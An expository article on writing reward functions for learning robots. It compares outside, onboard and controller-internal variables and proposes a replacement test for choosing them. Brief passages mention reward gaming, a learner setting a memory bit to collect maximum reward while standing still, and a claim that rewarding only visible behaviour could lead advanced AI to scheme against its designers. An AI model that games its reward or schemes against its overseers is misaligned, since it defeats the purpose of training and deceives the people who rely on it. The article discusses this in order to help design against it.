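# Designing reinforcement programs that judge an agent by observable behaviour rather than its internal states

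## What a reinforcement program is and what it can observe

A reinforcement program is software that observes an agent, typically a robot, and issues the rewards and punishments from which the agent learns. The term comes from Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti, who trained small mobile robots at the Politecnico di Milano in the 1990s. The more general term in machine learning is "reward function". The programmer has to decide whether the program will observe what the robot visibly does, such as whether it is getting closer to a lamp, or values inside the software that steers the robot.

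### Reinforcement learning in outline

Suppose a robot has two wheels, each driven by its own motor, and two light sensors at the front, one on each side. It must drive to a lamp somewhere in the room. Ten times a second, its controller, the part that turns sensor readings into actions, picks one of four moves: forward, backward, turn left or turn right. At the start it picks more or less at random.

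In reinforcement learning, the state, *s*, is everything about the present moment that affects what happens next. For this robot, that means its position, the direction it faces and the lamp's position. The action, *a*, is the move the robot makes. The dynamics determine which state follows from a given state and action. Because wheels slip and motors vary, the dynamics usually take the form of a probability, P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the chance of landing in state *s′* after doing *a* in *s*. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. In the textbook version, the policy takes the state itself as input, but a real robot has only its sensor readings, and two light readings are not enough to determine where it is or how far away the lamp is.

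After each step the agent receives a reward, *r*, which is a single number, positive for a reward in the everyday sense and negative for a punishment. The agent's task is to find a policy that makes the total of these numbers large, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 on reaching the lamp and 0 at every other step, and γ is 0.9. A policy that arrives on the tenth step scores 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, while one that wanders and arrives on the twentieth collects the same reward but scores only 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts, so whoever gives the rewards has to judge every move.

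The dynamics come from the robot's body and the room, the learning algorithm changes the policy, and the designer writes the reward. A reinforcement program is that reward written as executable code.

The program gives the learner very little information. *Incremental Robot Shaping*, a later paper by Urzelai, Floreano, Dorigo and Colombetti, gives this as a reason for preferring reinforcement learning in robotics. The trainer only has to produce a scalar evaluation of the behaviour. In supervised learning, the main alternative, someone has to supply an error value at every step, computed from a set of correct answers. For the light-seeking robot, the trainer would have to know the right wheel movements for every pair of light readings, which is much harder than noticing that the robot has moved closer to the lamp.

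The reinforcement program does not control how the learner uses the number. One of the learners in the experiments of Urzelai and colleagues was a small neural network that steered a two-wheeled robot away from obstacles. Its two output units, one per motor, turned the sensor readings into two probabilities. The network drew a random bit from each, and the two bits together gave one of four moves. If the program rewarded the move, the learning algorithm adjusted the network to make the same bits more likely for that pattern of readings. If the program punished the move, the algorithm made the opposite bits more likely. Punishing a left turn therefore made a right turn more likely, and punishing a forward move made reversing more likely.

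That last step assumes that the opposite of a wrong move is the right one. This isn't always true, since a robot that should not have gone forward may have needed to turn. But the assumption is part of the learner, not the program that gives out +1 and −1, so an engineer could replace the network with another learning method without changing the program. Urzelai and colleagues similarly claim that their own design accepts any reinforcement learning algorithm.

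### From animal training to a specification for robots

Dorigo and Colombetti called their approach robot shaping. The term "shaping" comes from experimental psychology and B. F. Skinner, and it means training an animal to do something it would never do by chance. To teach a pigeon to peck at a disc, a trainer first rewards it for facing the disc, then only for stepping towards it, then only for touching it. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky, 1997) describes shaping as gradually adjusting behaviour through strategically timed reinforcements, and presents a computational model of it that ran on a mobile robot. The robot started with "innate" behaviours, which were sequences of actions with conditions attached, and shaping edited those sequences until the robot could do several distinct tasks.

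The Milan group began with less built in. In their article *Robot shaping* (1994), Dorigo and Colombetti aimed to bring a robot to a predefined target behaviour through reinforcement learning, and they connected both simulated and real robots to the same learning system. One of the real robots was the small AutonoMouse. Dorigo's *Alecsys and the AutonoMouse* (1995) reported that it learned to approach a light source, even with noise and deliberate damage added. The light-seeking robot described above is a simplified relative of it. Colombetti, Dorigo and Borghi (1996) proposed "Behavior Engineering" as a technological field of its own, to provide methods and tools for developing autonomous robots, and Dorigo and Colombetti's book *Robot Shaping* (1998) collected this work.

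The learner in most of this work was a classifier system, invented by the computer scientist John Holland. It holds a collection of if-then rules, each with a condition, an action and a number called its strength. For the light-seeking robot, one rule might be "if the left sensor reads brighter than the right, turn left". *Crawling Towards the Light*, Shalizi's 1999 review of the book, explains the mechanism. At each step the system compares incoming messages with the conditions of all the rules. When matching rules propose conflicting moves, the system usually follows the stronger one. A reward strengthens the rules that caused the latest action and a punishment weakens them, and part of the change passes back to the rules that had activated those rules. A genetic algorithm breeds new rules from the strong ones. Dorigo and Colombetti's version, Alecsys, ran on parallel hardware and usually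 contained several classifier systems, each learning one piece of the task.

The reinforcement program was a piece of code separate from the controller which, in Shalizi's description, "alternately whacks the robot and tosses it a biscuit". He adds that in principle such a program need not depend on whether the controller is made of classifier systems, neural networks or anything else. Dorigo and Colombetti used classifier systems for convenience.

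This separation allowed a more ambitious view of the reinforcement program. Following the 1998 book, Urzelai and colleagues treat it as a high-level specification of the desired behaviour, which learning translates into a working controller. Learning resembles a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into machine code, except that learning also draws on the robot's encounters with the world. Suppose the left motor of the light-seeking robot is weaker than the right. The reinforcement program only rewards getting closer to the lamp, but the controller can still come to compensate, because moves that don't correct for the weak motor send the robot off course and earn less reward. Urzelai and colleagues call the translation "situated" because it responds to features of the robot and its surroundings that nobody has modelled and that the designer may not know about. However, the finished controller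 may be very hard to understand, and more so the longer the training has lasted.

A reinforcement program differs a little from a software specification, which describes what the finished system must do. A program that issues +1 or −1 after every move grades each move separately, and a series of well-graded moves may not produce the right behaviour overall. Shalizi thinks this is the hard part of the design, especially when the program has to train a part of the controller that coordinates several simpler behaviours. He would have preferred a program that judged only the overall result, but that runs into the credit assignment problem, in which a learner that receives a late reward has to work out which of many earlier actions earned it. Dorigo and Colombetti largely avoided this problem by giving reinforcement all the time. Shalizi still judged that devising the rewards was generally much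 easier than programming the behaviour by hand.

In the system of Urzelai and colleagues, the reinforcement program also determined when the robot learned. Its verdicts gave a running measure of how well a part of the controller was doing, and learning switched on whenever the share of positive verdicts fell below a threshold such as 90 percent. A program that measures the wrong thing would therefore also mistime the robot's training.

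### Three kinds of quantity a program can read

Urzelai and colleagues treat behaviour as the interaction between a robot's body and its environment. Obstacle avoidance, for example, looks different in an office than in a space full of small scattered obstacles. The light-seeking robot's target behaviour is likewise an interaction between its body, the room and the lamp, in which the body ends up next to the lamp over time. A reinforcement program can check three places for evidence of this.

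It can read an outside variable, which is any quantity that an observer could measure without access to the robot. The distance between the robot and the lamp is one. A camera on the ceiling can supply it, and in a simulation the program can simply look it up. If *d* is the distance now and *d′* the distance one step later, a simple rule is:

- +1 if *d′* < *d*
- −1 if *d′* > *d*
- 0 if the two are equal

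A reinforcement program can use an onboard reading, which is a value reported by the robot's own sensors. For the lamp task, the natural choice is the sum of the two light readings. The program gives +1 when the sum rises and −1 when it falls, so it doesn't need a camera. Similarly, the obstacle-avoidance program of Urzelai and colleagues gave −1 when the activation of the robot's proximity sensors increased and +1 when it decreased. They later fitted the robot with a gripper to collect small objects from an arena, and used the light barrier between the gripper's two fingers to teach it to tell objects from walls. When the robot lowered the gripper, the program gave +1 if the barrier detected something graspable. If the robot had tried to pick up a wall, the barrier detected nothing and the program gave −1.

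A reinforcement program can also read a controller-internal variable, which is a value inside the agent's controller. For example, if the robot's controller has a memory bit that its rules set to 1 when they classify the lamp as straight ahead, the program could issue +1 whenever that bit is 1. Other examples are the strength of a rule in a classifier system and the activation of a unit in a neural network. To use any of these, the program needs access to the controller, and the program's author needs to know which value to read and what it represents.

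A variable's kind depends on how the program gets its value, not on what the value describes. For example, the brightness of the lamplight where the robot stands is an outside variable if an experimenter measures it there with a light meter, and an onboard reading if it comes from the robot's own sensors. If the controller stores a copy of that reading and uses it some steps later, the copy is a controller-internal variable. All three values may agree for hours. If dust settles on the sensors, the light meter still gives the true value, but the onboard reading and the stored copy are both too low. If a faulty rule overwrites the memory, only the copy is wrong.

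"Inside" has to mean inside the controller's machinery, wherever it runs, because physical location doesn't determine which variables are internal. In the experiments of Urzelai and colleagues, the controller ran on a workstation, and a cable carried sensor readings from the robot and motor commands back to it every 100 milliseconds. Desktop computers also controlled most of Dorigo and Colombetti's robots. In such a setup, the controller's internal variables are outside the robot's body, while the onboard sensor readings originate within it.

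Battery charge is a good test case because it is internal to the robot's body and an onlooker cannot see it. It is still an onboard reading, because a charge indicator measures it just as a light sensor measures brightness. In the same experiments, Urzelai and colleagues replaced the real battery during training with a virtual one that ran down in 50 seconds. The charge was then only a number in software, but it was still an onboard reading because the controller received it as an input and did not compute it.

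Wheel speed is harder to classify because it is visible from outside, but a sensor on the axle would make it an onboard reading. It also differs from the command that the controller sends to the motor, which is the action *a* of the textbook account and sits on the border between the controller and the body. A motor with a flat battery may receive the command "forward" and not move, so a program that rewards forward motion should specify whether it means the wheel speed or the command.

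### Two meanings of "internal"

The literature uses the word "internal" for two of these three kinds, which makes papers harder to compare. In *A Taxonomy of Computational and Social Learning*, Morikawa, Agarwal and colleagues have sensors inform an agent of both the external state and its own internal states, meaning conditions of the agent that its sensors can report, such as battery charge. Colombetti and Dorigo (1994) instead use "internal state" for a value the controller keeps, such as a memory of which part of a task it has reached. They distinguish agents that choose each action from current sensory stimuli alone from agents that also use "some internal state". Shalizi reports that Dorigo and Colombetti saw little reason to prefer any one of "memory", "representation" or "goal" as the name for such a simple value, and that "state" has the advantage of fewer unwanted associations.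 The word is still ambiguous, since in reinforcement learning theory "state", the *s* in the formulas, covers the whole situation, including the lamp and the room.

The two senses of "internal" give different results when applied to the advice to ignore internal states when writing rewards. If "internal" includes sensor reports, the advice forbids a reward for rising light readings or a full battery. If it means inside the controller, the advice allows both rewards and rules out only those based on memory bits, rule strengths and activations. The debate over judging an agent by its observable behaviour concerns values inside the controller, so "internal" is best kept for them. Whatever the robot's sensors report is an onboard reading, even when the sensor measures something inside the robot.

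## Why the program should judge from outside

The advice to ignore controller-internal variables has two roots, B. F. Skinner's psychology and software engineering. Put together, they give an argument with four premises:

1. A trainer can change an agent's behaviour by rewarding what it visibly does, without any information about its inner states.
2. The designer wants a behaviour, so two controllers that produce it equally well are equally good.
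3. A program that reads only behaviour still works after an engineer replaces the controller, while a program that reads the controller usually does not.
4. A second observer can check an outside variable more easily than a controller-internal variable.

If all four premises are true, a reinforcement program should by default base its rewards on what the agent visibly does. A particular task could still give the designer a good reason to examine the agent's internal states.

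### Skinner's case for doing without inner states

One of Skinner's classroom demonstrations is close to a reinforcement program carried out by hand. *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?* (Skinner, 1950) describes a hungry pigeon in a small amphitheatre with a food hopper that the experimenter could open with a switch. The experimenter watched the pigeon's head against a scale on the opposite wall, gave food whenever the top of the head rose above a certain mark, and kept raising the mark. Within a few minutes the pigeon was walking about with its head as high as possible. As code, this would be a single comparison between head height and the current mark, plus a rule for raising the mark, with no reference to the pigeon's expectations or its nerve cells.

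Skinner gave the general argument in *The Possibility of a Science of Human Behavior*, the opening part of his book *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), which the B. F. Skinner Foundation put online in 2014. His example is a person with a glass of water in front of them. An experimenter can make drinking more likely by withholding water beforehand, heating the room or salting the person's food, and can make it very unlikely by getting the person to drink a lot first. Skinner describes a chain with three links: an operation from outside (withholding water), an inner condition (thirst) and a behaviour (drinking). If the operation determines the inner condition, and the inner condition determines the behaviour, then the operation determines the behaviour. With *x* for the operation, *m* for the inner condition and *b* for the behaviour:

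*m* = f(*x*) and *b* = g(*m*), so *b* = g(f(*x*))

An experimenter can study the combined function by varying *x* and recording *b*, without measuring *m*. The same reasoning applies if the links are probabilistic, as long as *x* affects *b* only through *m*.

Skinner also objected to how people usually fill in the middle link. If they call an animal thirsty because it drinks, its thirst can't explain the drinking. If they call it thirsty because it has had no water for a day, they are still relying on its outside history. A trainer told to "make it thirsty" still needs to know how. Skinner later added, in a passage the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes from *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, that even a helpful inner cause explains nothing until someone has explained the cause itself.

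This claim is narrower than the one people often attribute to behaviourism. In 1953 Skinner did not deny that people have inner states. He left them out because he thought them irrelevant to an account of behaviour as a function of external conditions. In the 1950 paper he also accepted that neural and mental events may occur and that other sciences may study them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes his research programme from methodological behaviourism, associated with John Watson, which holds that mental states are private and therefore not a proper subject for science. Two stronger views are that inner states do not exist, and that a word like "thirst" means only a tendency to behave in certain ways. Skinner came close to the second when he said that "he eats" and "he is hungry" describe a single set of facts. But he was criticising everyday explanations there, and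 the middle link of his three-link chain is a real inner condition.

The design rule does not depend on either of the stronger views. It would be absurd to claim that a robot has no inner states, since an engineer can print out its memory bits.

However, Skinner's argument is weaker when applied to robots. He conceded that independent information about the inner condition would be a "preferred" variable, because it describes the present and would save the experimenter from investigating the past. He did without it because it was seldom available and because nobody could alter the nervous system directly at the right moment. Neither reason holds for a controller running on a workstation, where an engineer can read and overwrite every value. Skinner's argument therefore supports the first premise, that a trainer can do without inner information, but the other premises have to show that a trainer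 should.

### Hempel and Chomsky on prediction

In *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958), the philosopher of science Carl Hempel examined the general form of Skinner's argument. According to this argument, science can do without theoretical terms, which refer to things nobody can observe directly. A term that doesn't help connect observable facts is unnecessary, and a law that connects those facts directly could replace one that does.

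Hempel rejected this conclusion because it assumes that theories exist only to let people deduce some observations from others. One of his examples was white phosphorus, which smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, burns the skin and catches fire at about 30°C. The smell, solubility and burns do not logically imply anything about a substance's ignition temperature. But a chemist who observes them has good reason to think that the substance is white phosphorus, and so to expect it to ignite at about 30°C. Without the concept of white phosphorus, the chemist could not make this inference. Hempel also valued theories for their simplicity and the discoveries they lead to.

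The same point applies to robots with memory. Suppose each of the light-seeking robot's two sensors reports one of ten levels, giving 100 possible pairs of readings, and the controller keeps one memory bit. Someone who knows the bit and the current readings has 200 cases to consider, while someone predicting the next move from the history of readings faces 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible histories after ten steps. Skinner's combined function exists, but looking at the bit is far easier for many purposes.

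This is a serious problem for Skinner's psychology, which aimed to predict behaviour. It matters much less for a reinforcement program, which only has to judge the robot's move after it happens. For the lamp task, two successive distances are enough to do that. The problem returns when the correct judgement depends on something the robot remembers. *Training agents to perform sequential behavior* (Colombetti and Dorigo, 1994) describes training situations like this, in which the trainer cannot tell by watching the robot whether a move was right or wrong.

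Noam Chomsky attacked Skinner's approach in his 1959 review of Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior*. Skinner had said that when someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response. Chomsky pointed out that the person could have said instead that the painting clashed with the wallpaper or hung too low, or have asked about last summer's camping trip. Skinner would have to say that a different property controlled each remark, and he could identify that property only after hearing the remark. The supposedly external cause would then be a guess about the speaker, which is much the same fault that Skinner found in people who infer thirst from drinking.

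Chomsky also argued that predicting the behaviour of a complex organism or machine would probably require knowing its internal structure as well as the stimuli that reach it. He denied that children learn to speak only because adults carefully reward the right sounds.

The review is very damaging as criticism of a theory of human language, but much of it does not apply to reinforcement programs, because a programmer cannot leave "stimulus" or "reward" vague. The programmer has to specify which quantity the code reads, and the reward is a number that the learner actually receives. Chomsky's painting example does, however, point to a limit of the design rule. If a designer wants a museum guide robot to answer visitors politely, there is no simple quantity to use in the way the lamp task uses distance. The program could count how often the robot says "please", which misses most of what politeness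 is, or it could ask a person to rate each answer. A rating still judges the robot from outside, but it relies mostly on the rater's understanding of language. Skinner would presumably reply that talk of intentions and meanings is useful only if it rests on observable events, as he wrote in 1953. That may be right, but the programmer still has to decide which events to use.

### Specification, implementation and Block's machine

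The second premise, that two controllers with equally good behaviour are equally good, comes from engineering. For example, a specification for a sorting program requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. Many implementations, each using a different sorting method, can meet this specification, and someone testing a program against it looks at the output.

Colombetti and colleagues presented Behavior Engineering as the counterpart of software engineering for autonomous robots. A later paper by Urzelai and colleagues, including Dorigo and Colombetti, separates three levels of a system. The functional level concerns what the system does in relation to its environment, the architectural level its internal structure, and the implementation level how engineers physically build that structure. The paper places behaviour, the target of the work, at the functional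 level. It adds that for the trainer, "the details of the learning process are usually irrelevant".

Ned Block's paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the best-known argument against judging by behaviour alone. Block imagined a machine that holds an hour-long typed conversation with a judge. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one and types the next line from it. After the judge replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine would answer as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

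Block argued that his machine could refute a claim about what intelligence is even if it were impossible to build in practice, because such a claim fails if a counterexample is possible at all. The objection that nobody could build it rests on the number of word strings involved. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ strings of 100 words. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ were sensible, 10²⁰⁰ would remain, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

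If Block is right, no description of behaviour can fully define intelligence. A designer can accept his argument and still judge the robot in the lamp task by its behaviour. A table with 100 entries, one for each pair of light readings, could steer the robot as well as a neural network does. If the robot reaches the lamp reliably, the designer has no reason to care that it is only looking up its moves, and may even prefer a table because it needs little computation and anyone can inspect it.

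Block's argument affects the design rule in two cases. The first is when controllers differ only in situations that don't come up during training. If two controllers choose the same actions with the same probabilities in every training situation, they have the same expected reward, and the program can't distinguish them. Suppose the lamp always stands in the north corner during training. A controller that has learned to steer towards light and one that has learned to drive to the north corner would both score perfectly, though moving the lamp would reveal the difference. Designers usually vary the training conditions to expose such differences, which still means judging from outside, but they can't try every condition.

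In the second situation, the designer cares about the inner process itself. A teacher who wants a pupil to understand long division will not be satisfied if the pupil has only memorised the test answers. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that rewarding only visible behaviour would lead advanced AI to scheme against its designers. In such cases the second premise is false, because the designer has a reason to prefer one of two controllers that have behaved alike so far.

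### How far the program can ignore the controller

The third premise is easiest to see when an engineer changes the controller, for example by replacing the light-seeking robot's classifier system with a neural network. A program that gives +1 when the robot gets closer to the lamp needs no change, but one that gives +1 when a certain memory bit is 1 stops working, because the network has no such bit. The engineer could search for a unit in the network that becomes active when the lamp is straight ahead. But the network may spread that information over many units, and a second training run from a different random start may put it somewhere else.

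Even before anyone replaces anything, a learner rewarded for the memory bit could also learn to set the bit to 1 at every step, earning the maximum reward while the robot stands still. Agents can exploit a badly chosen outside variable too, but the robot at least has to move to change its distance to the lamp, and an onlooker can see it move.

Urzelai and colleagues used this independence in a controller built from modules. Each module has a part that turns sensor readings into motor commands, which could be hand-written code, a neural network, a classifier system or any other suitable structure. An engineer could therefore write the easy behaviours by hand and train others in the same robot.

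But a program sometimes has to take account of how the controller is organised. Shalizi gives the example of a robot that should chase lights unless it hears a loud noise, when it should run for shelter. The trainer can train the whole behaviour at once, but it is usually faster to train one module to follow lights, another to run for shelter and a third to choose between them, because the first can then ignore noises and the second can ignore lights. To do this, the trainer has to know that the controller has these modules and what each is for, which Shalizi calls a drawback of the method. The trainer still doesn't need to know how each module works inside, but a program written for three modules would not fit a controller that had only one.

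The program must also suit the learner. A single reward for reaching the lamp would specify the task for any controller. But the network used by Urzelai and colleagues learned from a judgement of each move, so that reward would have taught it only about its last move. They warn that the trainer must know what kind of information will guide the learning process, even though the details usually don't matter. Chomsky's point about internal structure applies here, because the same rewards can produce different behaviour in different learners, so a program compatible with every controller may still work well with only some of them.

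Dario Floreano, another co-author of that paper, had reviewed Dorigo and Colombetti's book in *Engineering Adaptive Behavior* (1997), and Colombetti's *Book Precis* (1997) appeared with a reply to Floreano. The joint paper credits Floreano with advising designers always to know why they are using learning in a particular application. The reason can be to save the designers work, to cope with an environment that nobody can fully describe in advance, or to let the robot keep adapting to unforeseen changes.

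The reason for using learning affects how much the third premise matters. If the designers use learning only to save work and freeze the controller after training, a program tied to that controller may be good enough. If the robot has to keep adapting, its controller will keep changing, and a rule or network unit that meant one thing in the first week may mean something else in the tenth. A program that judges behaviour avoids that problem, but it needs a data source that is still available outside the laboratory.

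### Checking the program's verdicts

The fourth premise is that outside variables are easier for a second observer to check. Using the example of drinking a glass of water, Skinner noted that one can describe drinking so that any qualified observer will recognise it. Likewise, if the reinforcement program reports that the robot is 80 centimetres from the lamp, anyone with a tape measure can check.

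The memory bit is harder to check than an outside variable. Two engineers can read the same log and agree that the bit was 1 at a given moment, so it isn't private in the way that Watson thought mental states were. However, the log doesn't show what the 1 stands for. The programmer may have named the bit "lamp ahead", but training may have changed the rules that set it without changing the name. To find out whether the name still fits, the engineers would have to record where the lamp was each time the bit was 1. They would then be checking the bit against an outside variable, the lamp's position, which the program could have used in the first place.

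Skinner saw nothing wrong with inner causes in principle, but he warned that people tend to give them properties without justification because they are hard to observe. A robot's internal values are easy to observe, and the mistake is more likely to be in how people interpret them.

The premise is weaker for behaviour that takes judgement to recognise. Two visitors to the museum may disagree about whether the guide robot was polite, and measurement can't settle it. Even when everyone agrees on a measurement, it may measure the wrong thing. Skinner found that several visible quantities were poor measures of learning. A rat does not press a lever harder as it learns. Pigeons that had learned to peck a disc after a signal did so in about a third of a second. When Skinner gave them more food, they sometimes failed to respond, but when they did peck, they were about as quick as before. When the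 birds were free to peck repeatedly, their rate of pecking was much more informative. It rose as they learned, fell when the food stopped coming, and could vary by a factor of about 1,000. Anyone can check both reaction time and pecking rate from outside, but an experimenter who recorded only reaction times would have missed most of what changed.

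## Choosing the variables the program reads

Anyone could have timed Skinner's pigeons, but reaction time would still have been a poor thing to reward. A designer therefore needs a way to compare candidate variables before training starts. One useful question is what would happen to each of them if an engineer replaced part of the robot. The distance to the lamp means the same thing whichever motors the robot has, while a motor command may not. This gives a short procedure:

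1. Describe the robot, its environment and the target behaviour.
2. List the quantities that could show whether the target behaviour is happening.
3. For each quantity, ask whether it would keep its meaning if an engineer replaced the controller, a sensor, a motor or the whole body.
4. Keep the quantities that pass. If the program has to use one that fails, write down which replacement would invalidate it.

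Step 3 is the replacement test. A quantity keeps its meaning if the same value, or the same change in value, still indicates the same progress towards the target behaviour. The robot may perform much worse after the replacement and have to learn again, but the program should still teach it the target behaviour.

### The order of decisions in Behavior Analysis and Training

The procedure fits into Behavior Analysis and Training, or BAT, the development method that Colombetti and colleagues applied to two mobile robots and a manipulator. Urzelai and colleagues set out its order of decisions:

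1. The designer describes the robot, the environment and the target behaviour in enough detail.
2. The designer breaks the target behaviour down into simpler behaviours.
3. The engineers add and test any special sensors or moving parts that those behaviours need.
4. They build the parts of the controller and the connections between them, by hand or through learning. If they use reinforcement learning, they write the reinforcement program here.
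5. They assess the finished behaviour.

In their own experiment, Urzelai and colleagues used a Khepera, a round two-wheeled robot 55 mm across and weighing 70 grams. Its arena measured 40 by 60 cm and had white paper on the walls, a metal charging bar on one side and a 20-watt bulb above the bar. The robot had to keep moving as much and as long as possible, avoid obstacles and recharge its battery periodically. They divided this task into wandering, avoiding obstacles, following light and recharging.

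Only obstacle avoidance had its own learning algorithm. The engineers could program the robot to steer towards the light because there was a single lamp and the light grew steadily stronger towards it. Breaking a behaviour into parts can therefore save the designer from choosing a reward variable for a part that doesn't need training.

New hardware can also supply a variable that was missing before, as the light barrier did when Urzelai and colleagues added the gripper.

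Their outline leaves open how to choose among the available variables, and they end the paper by asking for a better understanding of how to compute reinforcements from sensory input. The replacement test is most useful just before the engineers finalize the robot's sensors, because they can still add an instrument if every available variable fails.

To list the candidate variables, a designer can use the three levels of influence on a robot's behaviour that Wales, Wells and Meeden distinguish in *Nature versus Nurture in Evolutionary Computation*: sensory state, behavioural expression and task achievement. For the light-seeking robot, these could be a high light reading, a turn towards the lamp and arrival at the lamp. At the sensory level, the designer rewards sensor values within a set range, believing that they accompany the desired behaviour. The replacement test checks whether they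 would still accompany it on a different robot.

### Four reward rules and three changes

Suppose the light-seeking robot now takes a speed for each wheel. The command (left 2, right 4) runs the right wheel faster, so the robot curves left. The light reading goes from 0 to 100 and reaches 100 right at the lamp. Four designers each propose a reward rule:

- Rule A gives +1 when an overhead camera sees the distance to the lamp shrink, and −1 when it grows.
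- Rule B gives +1 when the onboard light reading exceeds 80.
- Rule C gives +1 for the command (left 2, right 4) when the lamp is on the left, and for the mirror-image command when it is on the right. The camera shows which side the lamp is on.
- Rule D gives +1 when a rule named "steer to light" fires inside the controller. That rule compares the two light sensors and sends the command that curves towards the brighter side.

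With the original parts, all four rules favour approaching the lamp. A technician then swaps the leads to the two motors, fits light sensors that are half as sensitive, or replaces the classifier system with a neural network.

| Reward rule | Motor leads swapped | Light sensors half as sensitive | New controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: distance shrinks | Still correct | Still correct | Still correct |
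| B: light reading above 80 | Still correct | Never pays | Still correct |
| C: command towards the lamp | Pays for driving away | Still correct | Correct only if the commands use the same units |
| D: named rule fires | Pays for driving away | Still correct | Never pays |

The swapped leads do the most harm. Say the lamp is on the robot's left, 100 cm away. Before the swap, the command (left 2, right 4) brought the robot to 98 cm from the lamp. After the swap, the left wheel gets 4 and the right wheel gets 2, so the robot curves right and ends up 102 cm away. Rule A gives −1, and with more training the robot can learn to send (left 4, right 2) instead.

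Rule C still gives +1. If the robot keeps following the rule, it turns right until the lamp is behind it and slightly to its right. The mirror-image command then makes it turn left, so it again points away from the lamp. The robot settles into driving straight away from the light, with a perfect score in its reward log. Rule D has the same fault, because "steer to light" sends the same commands.

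Rule B still works after the swap because it doesn't depend on how the robot reached the bright area. However, it probably gives no reward at 98 cm or 102 cm, so the robot has little to learn from until it happens to get close.

With the new sensors, the reading right at the lamp is 50, and rule B never gives a reward. The designer could lower the threshold to 40, but would first have to know that the sensors had changed. A rule that gives +1 whenever the light reading rises needs no correction, because a rise from 60 to 64 becomes a rise from 30 to 32 and still earns the reward. However, if the sensor reports whole numbers and rounds down, readings of 60 and 61 both become 30, and the robot gets no reward for a small step in the right direction. The designer should therefore test the whole rule, including its thresholds, because the same variable can work in one rule and fail in another.

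Rule C may also fail after a change of controller. In *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Floreano and Mondada used a neural network whose two outputs ranged from 0 to 1. An output of 1 ran a wheel at full speed in one direction, 0 ran it at full speed in the other, and 0.5 stopped it. A rule that rewards (left 2, right 4) would never reward such a network. Motor commands are borderline evidence, much like the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, because an observer can read either without seeing what it leads to.

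Rule A passes every column, but the table covers only changes to the robot. The designer should also test changes to the program's own equipment. If every distance in the camera's picture is 10 percent too long, rule A still works, because it only compares one distance with the next. If somebody knocks the camera between two frames, the distance may appear to jump, and the program will reward or punish a move that the robot didn't make. The camera software could also fail to find the robot in a replacement body if it looks for a coloured sticker that only the old body has.

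Urzelai and colleagues trained the robot to grip objects 10 mm wide and then replaced them with objects 25 mm wide. At first the robot sometimes confused walls and objects. But the light barrier still detected anything graspable between the gripper's fingers, so the reinforcement program still judged the robot's behaviour correctly, and the robot readjusted without any change to the rest of its controller. A program that rewarded lowering the gripper only when the infrared readings matched a small object might have punished the robot for correctly picking up the larger ones.

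### The cost of measuring from outside

Rule A needs a camera over the room, software to track the robot and someone to keep both working. That is easy enough in a laboratory but much harder in a warehouse with many rooms or on a farm. Floreano and Urzelai (2000), in *Evolutionary Robots*, call devices such as satellite positioning and tracking cameras "ad hoc and expensive". They also warn against strong claims for results that depended on such equipment, because many real settings don't have it.

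The robot often can't make the same measurement itself. Floreano and Urzelai point out that neither wheel counters nor proximity sensors give reliable distances. The Khepera's proximity sensors send out infrared light and measure how much comes back, so the reading depends on the surface as well as the distance. A dark wall reflects less light than a white one, so it will seem further away.

Floreano and Mondada limited the need for outside measurement by training their robot on onboard values. They also built an external positioning system to help them analyse what a trained robot was doing. A device above the arena sent out laser beams, and an extra module on the robot detected them and worked out the robot's position, which went to a workstation every 300 milliseconds.

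Their method was artificial evolution, in which a computer tries out many controllers, scores each one and breeds new controllers from the best. The score is called fitness, and the fitness function plays the same part as a reward function, except that it usually judges a whole trial. For a robot driving round a looping maze, the fitness at each moment was

Φ = V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i)

Here V is the average speed of the two wheels, Δv is the difference between their speeds, and i is the strongest proximity reading, all scaled between 0 and 1. The first factor rewards speed, the second rewards driving straight, and the third rewards keeping away from walls. A robot with V = 0.8, Δv = 0.04 and i = 0.25 scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.48. If it spins on the spot at full speed, with its wheels turning in opposite directions, Δv is 1 and the score is 0.

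Because the robot supplied every number, the process could run unattended. Measuring by hand with a tape measure would have been impractical, since each of the 80 controllers in a generation had about 24 seconds on the robot and a generation took about 40 minutes.

However, wheel speed fails the replacement test, because wheels twice as large cover twice the ground with the same rotation. A robot caught on a doorstep too low for its sensors to detect would also score well while its wheels spun in place. A designer with an external camera can look for such cases by comparing the onboard score with the robot's actual movement in a sample of trials, and needs the camera only for those trials.

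### The case for signals the robot can compute itself

Floreano and Urzelai would accept that rule A judges behaviour, but not that it depends on a camera. They describe fitness functions by their position in a three-dimensional "fitness space".

The first dimension runs from functional fitness, which measures how the system works, to behavioural fitness, which measures the effects. Floreano and Urzelai give the example of a walking robot that Lewis and Fagg trained partly by scoring the rhythm of its controller's signals. Lewis and Fagg therefore had to know in advance which rhythm would make the robot walk. A behavioural fitness would instead score how far the robot got in a given time. Floreano and Urzelai note that a functional fitness can give the closest match to the behaviour the designer had in mind, but fails when the machinery changes, for example when a wheel wears and the robot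 starts to veer. A behavioural fitness lets the controller adjust, though it may produce unexpected behaviour, such as crawling instead of walking.

So far this supports the replacement test, but the labels "behavioural" and "functional" are less clear. Floreano and Urzelai count the state of a robot's motors as behavioural, while Scholarpedia's *Evolutionary Robotics* gives wheel speed as an example of a functional measure. A designer using the replacement test doesn't have to settle which label is right, because changing the wheel size already shows what is wrong with the variable.

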